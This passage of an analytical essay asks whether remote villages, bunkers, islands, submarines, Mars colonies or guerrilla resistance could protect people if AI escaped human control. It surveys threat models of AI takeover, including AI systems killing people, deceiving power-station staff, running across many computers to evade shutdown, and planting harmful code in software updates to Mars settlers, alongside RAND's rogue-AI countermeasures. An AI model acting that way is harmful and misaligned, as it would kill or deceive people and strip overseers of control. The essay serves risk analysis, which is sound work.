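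The last reason applies least to people who have given up advanced technology. A farming village with no computers is unlikely to build a rival soon, so an AI would need to do little more than check on it occasionally. A village that kept a workshop and an engineering library would be more worrying. But an AI might not trust even the farming village to stay harmless, because people can return to technology, as Vonnegut's townspeople do when they start repairing machines straight after smashing them.

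In a comment under the same essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replies that Soares never asks how much an AI would gain by killing people. Christiano guesses that it would get between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, which is almost nothing for a system that plans to settle other galaxies. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on protecting species they will never see. If sparing people takes so few resources, even a weak preference for or against their survival would outweigh anything the AI gained from their land.

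Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, agrees that an AI would give up very little by leaving people alone, but he doesn't think it would do so. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he calculates that an AI with a shell of solar collectors around the sun would lose about 0.000000045% of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with $170 billion, who doesn't give $77, the same share of his wealth, to everyone who wants it.

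A billionaire may ignore a stranger's letter asking for a small sum, so being able to spare something easily doesn't mean one will. But the same billionaire may give millions to a museum. Whether an AI would leave isolated people alone depends on its preferences, and a slight preference for sparing them might not lead it to give up even a little for them. A developer who would rather keep an old oak, but would much rather have another parking space, will cut the oak down, even if they own a thousand car parks and one more space hardly matters. A developer who sets aside a small part of every budget for trees would keep it. An AI with preferences like the second developer's would probably spare people, but one with preferences like the first's would not, and nobody can yet tell which kind training will produce.

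### How much a little concern would help

Ryan Greenblatt estimates the death toll in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, but describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative. If AI systems with bad goals took over, Greenblatt would expect about half of all living people to die, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%.

Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. It might develop some concern for them in training. It might also expect to meet aliens who would reward it for sparing people, or suspect that it was in a test and would be rewarded for kindness. After allowing for cases in which a small motive isn't enough, this leaves roughly a 70% chance that people survive the AI's industrial growth because of such a motive.

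A small motive to protect people might not be enough if the AI was impatient and unwilling to accept a month's delay. Several AIs might be racing for territory, and any that slowed down to protect people would lose ground to the others. Or the AI might never get round to protecting them. Human organisations are bad at carrying out minor wishes that have nothing to do with their main work, even when doing so would take very little effort, and an AI might be too.

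Industrial growth contributes 15 percentage points of the 25% chance of extinction, the takeover itself about 5, and an AI that wants people dead about 4. In the remaining 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, so the expected death toll is roughly half of all people.

Isolation would affect these parts differently. Greenblatt expects a takeover, or failed attempts at one, to kill many people because the AI wants to break resistance. It would presumably target armies, governments and large cities, so an isolated village would be much safer than average. Isolation would not help against industrial growth, the largest part, because heat that made cities uninhabitable would do the same to villages. An AI that wanted people dead would also look for those living in remote places.

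A reader who commented on the notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15%. The reader thinks an AI would care about actual human beings only if alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals people intend, had been considerably successful. That much success would probably have prevented a takeover. Greenblatt's 85% and the reader's 10 to 15% are both guesses about the minds of systems that don't exist yet, so the gap between them mostly reflects how little anyone knows.

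### Deals, and life on an AI's terms

People might also bargain for their survival before an AI took control. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Davidson asks why several rival AIs would deal only with one another. One of them could inform on the rest in return for a reward from people. Human courts and contracts might make people more credible partners than a group of AIs planning to break the law together. If a modest amount of resources gave an AI most of what it wanted, people would have to give up little to satisfy it.

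Finnveden supports offering such deals but thinks people probably wouldn't offer enough and might be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thinks people could not hold a superintelligent AI to a bargain at all, because it would betray them once they stopped being useful and would rig any tool it gave them for checking its honesty. Ruthenis is right about an AI that keeps promises only under threat. An AI that valued keeping its word could still keep a promise, but it would have to get that value from its training.

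People who had already withdrawn would have little part in these negotiations, because they would have no AI systems to testify for or against and no computing power to offer as a reward. Governments and AI companies would negotiate instead, and could trade away remote land without asking anyone who lived there.

People who withdrew might survive but lose most of the life they had withdrawn to protect. According to Redwood Research's notes, an AI with very slight concern for people could boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter. It could also scan their brains and run the copies as software, which might take far fewer resources. Villagers moved to a shelter would have survived in the sense used in Vermeer's study, but they would have lost their fields and their self-government.

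Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers collapsed once cars replaced them. Most of the remaining horses survive because some people like having them around. Wild horses in the American West are an example of this kind of protection for animals living outside the human economy. Hunters killed large numbers for pet food until Congress protected the horses in 1971, after a campaign that included thousands of letters from schoolchildren. They still live on open land and find their own food. But they share the grass with cattle, so the government decides how many horses the land can support and uses helicopters to round up the rest.

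## Could bunkers, islands or Mars keep people out of reach?

An AI's attitude to people would matter less to anyone it could not find or reach. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly told staff, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) lists this remark alongside other technology leaders' preparations. Sam Altman said in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and a patch of land in California he could fly to. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began building an underground space of about 460 square metres in Hawaii, though he says it isn't a doomsday bunker.

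Bunkers, islands or a Mars settlement could be very useful in an epidemic or a nuclear war. Researchers who study refuges have mostly asked whether a small group could outlast a disaster like that and then help to rebuild. If people lost control of AI, the danger might never pass, and the group might never get the chance to rebuild.

### What refuges were designed to do

*Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) describes a good refuge as isolated from the disaster, hidden from desperate survivors, and able to feed itself. People should live there all the time, because nobody knows when the disaster will come. They should also have seeds, tools, a library and a way to watch the outside world so they can tell when to leave. The highest standard is surface independence, which means complete isolation from the Earth's surface. Such a refuge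 could be underground, underwater or in space.

Beckstead (2015) argues in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* that a refuge would pay off only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can help civilisation recover when people outside could not. Earthquakes fail the third condition because they leave too many other survivors. Beckstead calls runaway AI an "overkill" scenario, like an alien invasion, because such a powerful hostile force could easily destroy whoever was left.

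The case for refuges is strongest between these extremes, in a global food crisis or a collapse of society. Even then, Beckstead thinks they would add little to what the world already has. Switzerland has bunker space for its whole population, submarines are at sea all the time, and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples know how to live without modern technology. A refuge might still help by keeping food, tools and skilled people together while other survivors were scattered.

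Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green are more optimistic because moderate disasters are much more common than extreme ones. In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, they illustrate this with asteroids, which become about 30 times rarer with each tenfold increase in size. If a refuge affected survival only for asteroids about 10 kilometres across, it would matter in roughly 3% of impacts. Only about 0.1% would be too large for anyone to survive.

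This reasoning doesn't apply to a hostile AI, and Turchin and Green themselves class malicious superintelligence as always overkill. An asteroid's size doesn't depend on how deep people have dug, but an AI could notice that some people had survived its first attack and prepare a second one against them.

### How few people could start again?

Ecologists have a rule of thumb that a population needs at least 50 members to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep adapting in the long term. The rule counts only members who can have children, so a human group would have to be larger. Turchin and Green suggest 100 to 1,000 people. They think the 155-person crew of an American Ohio-class submarine could be enough if it included enough women, but one accident could reduce it below the minimum.

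Genetic studies suggest that about 70 people founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas. This evidence probably makes small groups look safer than they are, because groups that died out left no descendants to study. Pitcairn Island in the Pacific has supported about 50 people in recent times, but an earlier population there disappeared.

Recovery would be slow. Robin Hanson has argued that a refuge housing as few as 100 people could greatly improve humanity's chances. If 100 people doubled their number every 22 years, as the Amish have recently done, they would have 8 billion descendants in under 600 years. But survivors would lack the hospitals and well-stocked economy that the Amish have around them. Jason Matheny, another early advocate of refuges, expected repopulation to take thousands of years.

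A group large enough to avoid inbreeding would still be far too small to run an industrial economy, which might take millions of people. Hanson doubts that 100 people could support even a farming society. He therefore suggests stocking refuges with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with their tools. These people would probably do better than bankers with a library of engineering books.

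### Which islands rank highest, and for what?

In Turchin and Green's *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, the ideal island is several thousand kilometres from any large settlement and preferably has no airport. It has 100 to 1,000 inhabitants, fertile land, fresh water, ores, its own energy supply and a harbour. It also has a mountain at least a kilometre high, in case of tsunamis.

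The pair compare 15 islands and especially like Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. It is about 3,000 kilometres from Réunion, and the return voyage takes 28 days. About 45 people live there at a scientific station. The archipelago has fish, birds and some 3,000 sheep, but no large trees, so survivors who hadn't brought tree seeds or shipbuilding materials might never be able to leave.

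Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson looked instead for whole countries that could keep an advanced society going. In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020), they compared 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders, using nine measures of location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the rest well behind.

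*Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021) combined 14 indices to score island countries as refuges on a scale from 0 to 1. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58. Newswise reports that Japan and Cuba came next, and that the indices included education, military capability, health security and vulnerability to climate change.

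A country can score well on these measures without being self-sufficient. In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, Boyd and Wilson (2022) found that New Zealand could probably feed itself after a disaster that dimmed the Sun. But without trade, its energy supply would be precarious and it would struggle to make essential parts. Society could break down quickly as a result.

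In August, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *No Place to Hide?*, a wider review of 152 documents about nuclear war, volcanoes, asteroids, cyberattacks, solar storms, pandemics and electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions. They found no place that could withstand all of these. Australia came closest, but it would still need imported fuel and medicine. They caution that a small group of researchers wrote many of the relevant papers on Australia and New Zealand, so other good candidates may have had less attention.

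The assessment did not cover loss of control over AI. Including it could change the ranking, because the large industrial base that counts in Australia's favour would be impossible to hide from a hostile AI.

### When the danger searches and does not end

Refuge designers could concentrate on keeping people alive for long enough because disasters such as asteroid impacts and radioactive fallout do not search for survivors or adapt to get into bunkers. A hostile AI could do both, so people would also need to hide from it, and some of the features that keep them alive would reveal where they are.

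Building a bunker requires contractors, permits and deliveries, all of which leave records that an AI could use to detect it. An AI trained on news articles would already know about Zuckerberg's shelter in Hawaii. If OpenAI's staff had planned a bunker by email, an AI with access to the company's computers could have read the plans.

A bunker also gives off heat, which has to be removed or the people inside would overheat. Baum and colleagues consider sending it to the surface, into rock or groundwater, or into a glacier. Growing food under lamps would make the heat much harder to remove. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. If crops turn 2% of the light they receive into edible energy and lamps waste half their electricity, feeding one person takes about 10 kilowatts of electricity. A refuge for 100 people would then release about a megawatt of heat day and night. Stored food would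 avoid most of this heat, but it would run out.

Remote islands are easier to find than bunkers because they appear on maps. During the Second World War, German ships used remote southern islands as secret bases, and the Allies sent cruisers to Kerguelen to check for them. Turchin and Green think hunting small groups that posed no immediate risk might take too many of a hostile AI's resources, but that this could change. If its factories kept making drones, searching would take up a smaller share of its resources every year.

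Submarines are the best of these refuges for hiding, since navies design them to evade a searching enemy. They can move, and the sea carries away the heat from their reactors. But *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which drones kill submarine crews as well as people in bunkers, and a submarine can't stay at sea forever.

**Supply.** Most existing refuges hold food for months, as these figures from Beckstead and Turchin and Green show.

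| Refuge | People | How long it can last without outside supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss communal bunkers | The whole population | About 4.5 months |
| Private shelters from one American company | 8 to 200 adults each | 6 months to 5 years, according to the company |
| Ohio-class submarine today | 155 | 3 to 6 months underwater |
| Ohio-class submarine converted into a refuge | 155 | About 5 years |
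| International Space Station | 6 | About 3 months |

The five-year figure for the converted submarine is based on replacing its missiles with an equal weight of supplies. An Ohio-class submarine carries 24 missiles of 59 tons each, or 1,416 tons. At 5 kilograms per person per day, that many tons of food, medicine, clothing and spare parts would last 155 people 1,827 days.

**Repair.** The submarine's reactor could run for 15 to 20 years without new fuel, so the crew would have power long after they ran out of food. But barnacles and corrosion damage the hull, machinery breaks, and current systems for removing carbon dioxide from the air use up chemicals. Turchin and Green estimate that the submarine could last about five years without an overhaul in port. They suggest carrying more spare parts and metal 3D printers, and keeping the submarine still in deep water to reduce wear on its engines.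 These measures might add some years, but the crew would still have no dock for an overhaul.

Some disasters fade while people wait in a shelter. A cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon that nobody is known to have built, would spread radioactive cobalt-60, which loses half its radioactivity every 5.3 years, so only about a thousandth would remain after 53 years. An AI that can maintain itself and build new machines would not fade in this way, and it may be stronger after 53 years than when people went in.

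A refuge is also meant to let its occupants come out later to plant crops, contact other survivors and restart industry. These are the activities most likely to draw a hostile AI's attention. If the occupants never came out, a few people could survive for a while, but they could not rebuild civilisation.

A refuge that can last a long time is harder to hide. A farming community on an island could survive for centuries, but it would live in plain view, while a submarine crew could hide very well for five years. Combining the two, as Turchin and Green recommend for natural disasters, works if the danger has passed by the time the crew goes ashore.

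An indifferent AI would not search for anyone, but several items on Turchin and Green's list, including ores, abundant energy and a harbour for large ships, would also suit an AI looking for somewhere to build. The islands best suited to people might therefore be among the first it used.

In a slow loss of control, by contrast, nobody would know when to enter a refuge. Beckstead leaves totalitarian rule and falling birth rates out of his analysis because refuges would do little about such gradual changes. Someone who spent five years underground would miss years in which voters and workers might still have influenced the outcome.

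### Disasters in which a refuge would help

Refuges would protect people better against limited rogue AI, which might run out of supplies before they did. Turchin and Green imagine a computer virus that makes a large army of military drones attack everyone they meet. People on a remote island without robots could survive until the drones ran out of fuel, batteries or ammunition. Unlike a superintelligent AI with its own factories, these drones could not replace what they used.

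Rogue AI could cause a long failure of power and networks, and so could governments that switch off the electricity to stop it. Jehn and colleagues find that places with little digital technology, local fuel such as wood, and farms that use few artificial fertilisers would probably cope best. Old equipment can also help. After Russian cyberattacks disrupted Ukraine's electricity grid, engineers went back to controlling it by hand, which operators of more modern grids may be unable to do.

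For a country, stores of spare parts and fuel would matter more than walls, and isolation could do harm by keeping help away. For example, an island that closed its borders to keep out a disease might need electrical transformers from abroad.

Islands have their best record against disease. New Caledonia and American Samoa used quarantine to keep out the 1918 influenza and had no deaths from it. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship land its passengers and lost about a fifth of its people. During the Covid-19 pandemic, islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere, according to figures in Jehn and colleagues' review. Governments that tried to exclude or eliminate the virus did especially well, though many also had the advantage of governing islands.

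An AI-assisted pandemic might be much worse than either of these. Somebody could use AI to design several diseases, perhaps ones that are slow to cause symptoms, and release them in many places at once. An island would have to close its borders before anyone there was ill, or keep a smaller refuge permanently isolated. Turchin and Green suggest blocking New Zealand's runways to stop large aircraft full of infected refugees from landing.

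Quarantine works mainly against diseases that spread from person to person. Migrating birds could carry an engineered disease to a remote island, and Beckstead notes that someone determined to kill everyone could spray isolated peoples from crop-dusting aircraft. A refuge would therefore protect people better from a terrorist group that had used AI to make a virus than from a hostile AI with its own aircraft.

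### Mars and the machines that could follow

In 2012 Elon Musk showed Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, around his rocket factory. Musk said that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness if Earth suffered a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats. According to Walter Isaacson's *The control key* (2023), Musk was silent for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

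In the New York Times version, which Gizmodo quotes, Hassabis replied that the plan would work only as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them there. This is a reason to think Mars would fail as a refuge, whereas in Isaacson's version Hassabis gives another reason to want a refuge.

In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin similarly argued that a superintelligent AI that turned against people, unlike a pandemic or a nuclear war, might leave no survivors. He added that "even Mars may not be safe."

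Distance would delay machines much longer than software. A spacecraft usually takes six to nine months to reach Mars, and good launch opportunities come only about every 26 months. A radio signal takes 3 to 22 minutes, depending on where the planets are. An AI on Earth controlling robots on Mars would wait up to 44 minutes to see the result of each command, so it would do better to send a copy of itself.

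At 4 million bits a second, roughly what a good Mars orbiter can manage today, a one-terabyte AI model would take about 23 days to reach Mars. A settlement with thousands of people would want a much faster link, which would shorten that time. The copy would need a computer powerful enough to run it, and settlers might refuse to install it. But they would probably receive constant software updates from Earth for the machines that control their air, water and power, and an AI could hide something harmful in one of those. A ventilation fault that would be a nuisance in a village on Earth, where people can open a window, could kill everyone in a Mars settlement.

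Settlers on Mars could switch off the radio link to Earth and write their own software. But unless they also made their own computers, medicines and replacement parts, an AI that controlled the Earth could defeat them by cancelling shipments. Even an AI that was indifferent to them, rather than hostile, might have no reason to keep sending supplies.

Nobody is close to building a settlement that could survive a loss of control over AI. In 2017, Turchin and Green estimated that a serious space refuge would cost more than $1 trillion, while converting an old submarine into a refuge would cost $100 million to $1 billion. They noted that people in the space refuge would eventually have to return to Earth because nobody had worked out how to make one self-sufficient. Musk's plan involves moving a million people to Mars.

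Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic is a cheaper place to test whether people could build a self-sustaining base. About six people use a small research station there for part of each year to simulate life on Mars, and they can't grow their own food. Turchin and Green argue that if people can't build a self-sustaining base on Devon Island, they certainly can't build one on Mars. The island has breathable air, and a village with regular supplies is only 165 kilometres away.

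### Leaving early for a new colony

Space might be more useful for escaping a slow loss of control, since nobody would be hunting the people who left. A reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* proposed this in a discussion of the paper, arguing that a small group that founds a colony starts out in control of it, whatever is happening to institutions on Earth. Groups have left declining societies and started again before, and some of them built greater ones.

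A colony's small size would also help, because a few hundred founders committed to human control could agree on rules much more easily than a country could. The colony could still succeed even if 99% of people in the founders' home country had lost their influence, provided the founders had enough money to leave.

Another reader objected that a hostile AI takeover would not stay on one planet, and that colonies able to survive without the Earth were probably decades away. The first reader answered that the proposal was only about gradual disempowerment, in which people could use AI to design rockets and habitats while they still had the money and influence to build them. The first reader argued that this would produce viable colonies sooner than in a world without advanced AI.

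The objector granted that colonies would arrive sooner but said that colonies built by AI and dependent on it would face the same risk as Earth. This is the stronger objection, because a second settlement adds protection only if the same disaster is unlikely to strike both. If both relied on the same AI models to run their power and medical care, the people in both could lose control in the same way.

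Founders could try to use AI to build the colony and then give up the AI. This would be much harder on Mars than it is for the Amish, who have air, rain and their neighbours' hospitals. A few hundred settlers could not do all the essential jobs by hand, so they would have a strong reason to automate. The shortage of workers would give every settler bargaining power at first, but each robot that made life easier would reduce it.

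The founders of a Mars colony would still depend partly on institutions on Earth. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for authorising and supervising what their companies do in space. People who wanted to escape a government that was slowly slipping out of human control would therefore need its permission to launch, and for many years afterwards they would probably depend on its rockets for spare parts.

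## Could separate communities fight back?

People who could neither hide from an AI nor bargain with it might try to fight it. Weaker sides have won a fair number of wars against much stronger enemies, often without defeating their armies.

### How often the weaker side wins

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) found that the weaker side won nearly 30% of wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. Arreguín-Toft measured strength by multiplying each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halving the stronger side's figure because great powers have commitments elsewhere. By this measure, the United States was about 50 times as strong as North Vietnam in 1965.

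Arreguín-Toft attributes the results to how the two sides fought. A side can fight directly, by trying to destroy the other's forces, or indirectly, by trying to destroy its will to fight. The weaker side fights indirectly through guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side does so by attacking civilians. When both sides used the same approach, the stronger one won 76% of the time. When their approaches differed, as when a regular army chased guerrillas, the weaker side won 63% of the time. Those wars also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7, so the stronger side had more time to lose patience.

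Weaker sides have won more often over time, and wars in which the two sides take opposite approaches have become more common. The data in this table on victories come from the 2005 book that grew out of the article, and the data on approaches come from the article itself.

| Period | Wars in which the weaker side won | Wars with opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 20.5% | 10.1% |
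| 1900–1949 | 34.9% | 16.1% |
| 1950 onwards | 51.2% | 22.2% |

The two columns rise together, but the second probably doesn't explain the first. Adrien Schu reviewed the book in *How the Weak Win Wars. A theory of asymmetric conflict* (French Ministry of Defence, 2013). The two sides used opposite approaches in only 22 of the book's 173 wars. Weaker sides won 14 of those and 35 of the other 151, so most of their victories came in wars that the theory predicted they would lose. Schu concludes that something else must have changed, because even when both sides used the same approach, the weaker side's success rate rose from 7% in the early nineteenth century to 32% after 1950.

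The article also counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. Unfinished wars all fall in the last period, so this rule may exaggerate the recent rise. But it is sensible for judging the chances of a community that only wants to be left alone, because a lasting stalemate would be good enough.

### Why strong powers give up

Andrew Mack gave an earlier explanation in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975). France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 troops there but lost the war, even though its defeat at Dien Bien Phu involved only 3% of those troops. France could have sent more, and so could the United States, which had less than 0.25% of its population in Vietnam at the height of the war there.

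According to Mack, the two sides had different things at stake. The Vietnamese could not invade France or the United States, so neither country had to win to survive, and the war competed with each government's other spending. The Vietnamese were fighting an occupier at home and would put up with far more. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger as saying, "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose." As deaths and taxes mounted, people in the stronger country turned against the war and one another.

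Dictatorships can tire of a war too. Portugal allowed no protests against its wars in Africa, but the fighting divided its rulers, and in 1974 a group of army officers overthrew the government, largely to end the wars.

A power that believes it is fighting for survival is less likely to hold back. The Soviet Union thought its security was at risk in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and it quickly crushed resistance in both. Mack expected white settlers in Rhodesia and South Africa to be more formidable than a much larger colonial power, because they had nowhere to withdraw to and would hardly limit the force they used. White rule did end in Rhodesia in 1980 and in South Africa in 1994, but both economies depended on black workers and foreign trade. An AI that needed neither would be under less pressure than the settlers.

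Arreguín-Toft objects that great powers often persuade themselves that a distant war is vital, so being strong doesn't reliably make them care less. But his main example, Vietnam, fits Mack's explanation fairly well. As Schu points out, Arreguín-Toft concedes in his book that the Vietnamese communists had lost the military contest by 1969, and the Americans still withdrew. Soviet forces in Afghanistan attacked civilians on a large scale, which should work against guerrillas according to his theory, but they withdrew too. The stronger side's willingness to continue seems to have mattered more than either side's tactics.

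### What insurgents would lack against an AI

Guerrillas need a sanctuary and a population that will supply food, information and recruits. Many have also had weapons from abroad and an opponent that eventually tired of fighting.

Fighters can use a forest as a sanctuary. In the mid-nineteenth century, Chechen fighters ambushed Russian columns and disappeared into the beech forests, until the Russians felled thousands of trees and brought up heavy artillery. An AI with drones could search a forest without cutting it down. A friendly country across the border would be a better sanctuary, but none would exist if AI had taken over everywhere.

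Outside supplies would have to come from the same friendly country. Arreguín-Toft found that even without outside support, weaker sides were three times as likely to win when the two sides used different strategic approaches as when they used the same one. That is mildly encouraging, but those guerrillas could buy or capture rifles, which work well against soldiers. People fighting robots might need electronics that only a large industrial economy can make.

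Mao Zedong compared guerrillas to fish and the population to the sea they swim in. A seceded community has separated itself from the wider population that could hide its fighters. Everyone who lives there is a member, so an attacker doesn't need to tell fighters from bystanders. The community also has fields and children to protect, whereas guerrillas survive by giving up ground. Direct defence of its land against a stronger army usually fails, but if its fighters retreat to the hills, they leave their families to the enemy.

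After the British captured one of their capitals in 1900, Boer commanders in southern Africa chose guerrilla war, partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. The British put Boer families in camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died. Arreguín-Toft concludes that guerrilla war can bring prohibitive losses when the enemy shows no restraint or aims to destroy the population. Separate communities fighting hostile AI would face that kind of enemy.

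An AI in power would not answer to voters or lose human soldiers, and it might be able to replace its losses quickly. Suppose an AI had twelve million robots and lost 3% of them, the share of French troops who fought at Dien Bien Phu. At the production rate in *AI 2027*, a million a month, it could replace them in about eleven days.

An AI might still stop fighting for other reasons. An indifferent AI would have no pride to protect, so it could leave a valley alone if taking it would use more resources than the valley was worth. But it would also weigh endless raids against the effort of killing the raiders once, and it might not be reluctant to kill them. If several AI systems shared power, they might disagree about a war, as Portugal's rulers did, though nobody can count on that.

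In a slow loss of control, the robots would still carry out the orders of human governments, and voters might object. Mack notes that American bombing drove more civilians from their homes in Laos than in Vietnam but caused far less controversy, because the authorities kept reporters out. Automated policing could be even easier to ignore, since no officers would come home injured. Violent resistance would probably frighten off voters whose support it needed, and nonviolent campaigns have a better record.

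### While AI still needs people

The insurgents Mack described had to wear their opponents down because they couldn't reach the factories and parliaments of France or the United States. People who lost control of AI in the next few years would start in a much stronger position, because they would already be inside the power stations, chip factories and data centres it depends on, running them.

These places need constant attention. While Meta was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. Software restarted most of the runs without human help, but it couldn't replace a broken chip. An AI that drove people out of such buildings would face the same repair problem as a seceded village, on a much larger scale. Cutting off its electricity would work much faster than refusing to make new chips, because the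 AI could run for some years on the chips it already had.

Companies can turn off individual servers, but a strong AI would run on many computers with no single off switch, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). To shut it down, staff at each site would have to realise that something was wrong, agree on what to do, and trust that people at other sites would do the same. The AI could pay them well and hide what it was doing. Cutting its power could also cut off hospitals and water pumps, which gives even alarmed officials a reason to wait.

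Ben Zweibelson, who directs a strategy group at US Space Command, thinks people who expect to starve a superintelligent AI of power are merely hoping that an old strategy will still work. His article for Marine Corps University Press, *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), doesn't explain how the AI would keep the electricity on. Its most likely method would be to deceive the people who run the power stations, which could fail. The risk of deception is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't show that people would be unable to cut the power.

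How long people would keep this leverage depends on how long an AI would need human workers, which is uncertain. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical rogue AI that decides building a successor would be too risky, because it would first have to solve the alignment problem in secret to be sure the successor shared its goals. Such an AI might need human workers for longer. But ordinary commercial automation of mines, factories and power stations could end that need sooner, even if no AI is working toward that.

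### RAND's options of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do if a catastrophic rogue AI had spread around the world. It considers three measures that one country might take alone and at short notice, and assumes that the AI could already survive without human maintainers.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, because the electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how much equipment this would disable, since buildings shield what is inside them. The pulse could also wreck the electricity grids that people need to survive and keep fighting, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike. If the AI had protected robots or stored backups, it might recover sooner than people did.

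A worldwide internet shutdown would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to work together. But the internet has no centre, much of it is outside American control, and a capable AI might find other routes. A shutdown would also disrupt banks, public safety and the communications of the people hunting the AI. Even if the shutdown succeeded, those people would have to find and remove every copy.

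The remaining option is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs or to find and delete it. Vermeer thinks this option is more likely to work than the others, though still highly speculative. The programs could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power. But a program with enough restraints to stay under control might be too weak to win, and one without them could become a second rogue AI.

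Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable. Countries that had planned together would have better choices, including quick local action. The lack of a good remedy makes prevention more important. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, but says they would probably be better than a nuclear pulse when the targets are known. They would work best early on, while the AI still runs in buildings that people can identify and enter.

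Governments would probably make these decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In a real emergency, people in a remote valley might not learn what such officials had decided until their power went off.

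### Once AI can maintain itself

People lose most of this leverage when machines can mine the ore, make the chips and mend the power lines. There may be no obvious date when this happens. Robots could take over power stations years before they could build a chip factory, and an AI with a large stock of spare parts might manage without people for a while before it could do so permanently.

After that, people would be much like Mack's insurgents, attacking from outside while their opponent could replace what they destroyed. But they would lack the insurgents' main advantage, a public on the other side that wanted the war to end. They also couldn't count on there being a single headquarters to attack, as there often is in fiction.

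Damage to something rare could still slow the AI down. If only one factory made an essential part, losing it might hold up production for months. The delay would help most if people somewhere still had an army and trustworthy AI systems to take advantage of it. If they had neither, the AI could rebuild the factory and guard it better.

### Would seceded communities help?

While AI still depends on people, the most useful opponents are those with physical access to the infrastructure it needs. Suppose a regional electricity grid has forty trained control-room operators, and the ten who worry most about AI leave to start a farm, with no experience of farming. The grid company would replace them with people who worried less, or with software, and the resistance would lose ten people who had access to the control room.

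Someone with no such access would give up less by leaving, and a self-sufficient community could do some good. Governments would hesitate to shut down the power or the internet because so many people depend on them. If a region could manage for a month without either, its government could order a shutdown sooner. But most people live in cities, and a village with its own wells doesn't help them. Emergency water, stored food and paper records in cities would make a shutdown much easier to survive without anyone having to secede.

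A community would also preserve only the skills it used. Farmers who plough with horses know how to live without a grid, but not how to disconnect a data centre safely or restart a power station. Engineers keep those skills by practising them on real equipment. A large town that ran its own power station and hospital without AI would better preserve the skills needed in this period, and it could do so without seceding.

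Once AI could maintain itself, people would give up less leverage by withdrawing to a remote community. Such a community could shelter fighters, as the Jamaican mountains sheltered the Maroons, but everyone who lived there would then share the fighters' danger.

### Two wars beyond human control

Zweibelson describes what he calls phantasmal war, a conflict that people may be unable to see or understand. A superintelligent AI could use forged videos, market crashes and untraceable cyberattacks, rather than destroy an army, until people no longer agreed on what was real. He expects a human resistance to lose without realising it. He mentions rich people living off the grid and bands of survivalists fighting the machines, but only as variations on the pessimists' view. He writes that "one cannot escape or build defensive ramparts" against superintelligence.

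In his opening scenario, an American AI takes control of US defences on 27 May 2030. Within twelve hours, its Chinese counterpart judges that the takeover is almost certainly a threat and responds. The two systems can't harm people directly, but they destroy each other and ruin virtually all advanced technology. People return to seventeenth-century conditions overnight, and neither country is sure who won.

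The scenario is a short piece of fiction, and it doesn't explain how the damage would reach nearly every machine on Earth. Its comparison with the seventeenth century is also too optimistic. Roughly 600 million people were alive in 1700, and they had the animals, tools and knowledge their way of life required. Today, more than eight billion people would have to manage without tractors, factory-made fertiliser or refrigerated lorries.

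A community that had already withdrawn would be much better off in this situation. It would have no machines to fight, and it could keep farming if it had seeds, draught animals and people who knew how to use them. The main danger would be hungry neighbours, as it was for the Moriori. The community could teach some of its neighbours to plough with horses, but not in time for the first winter.

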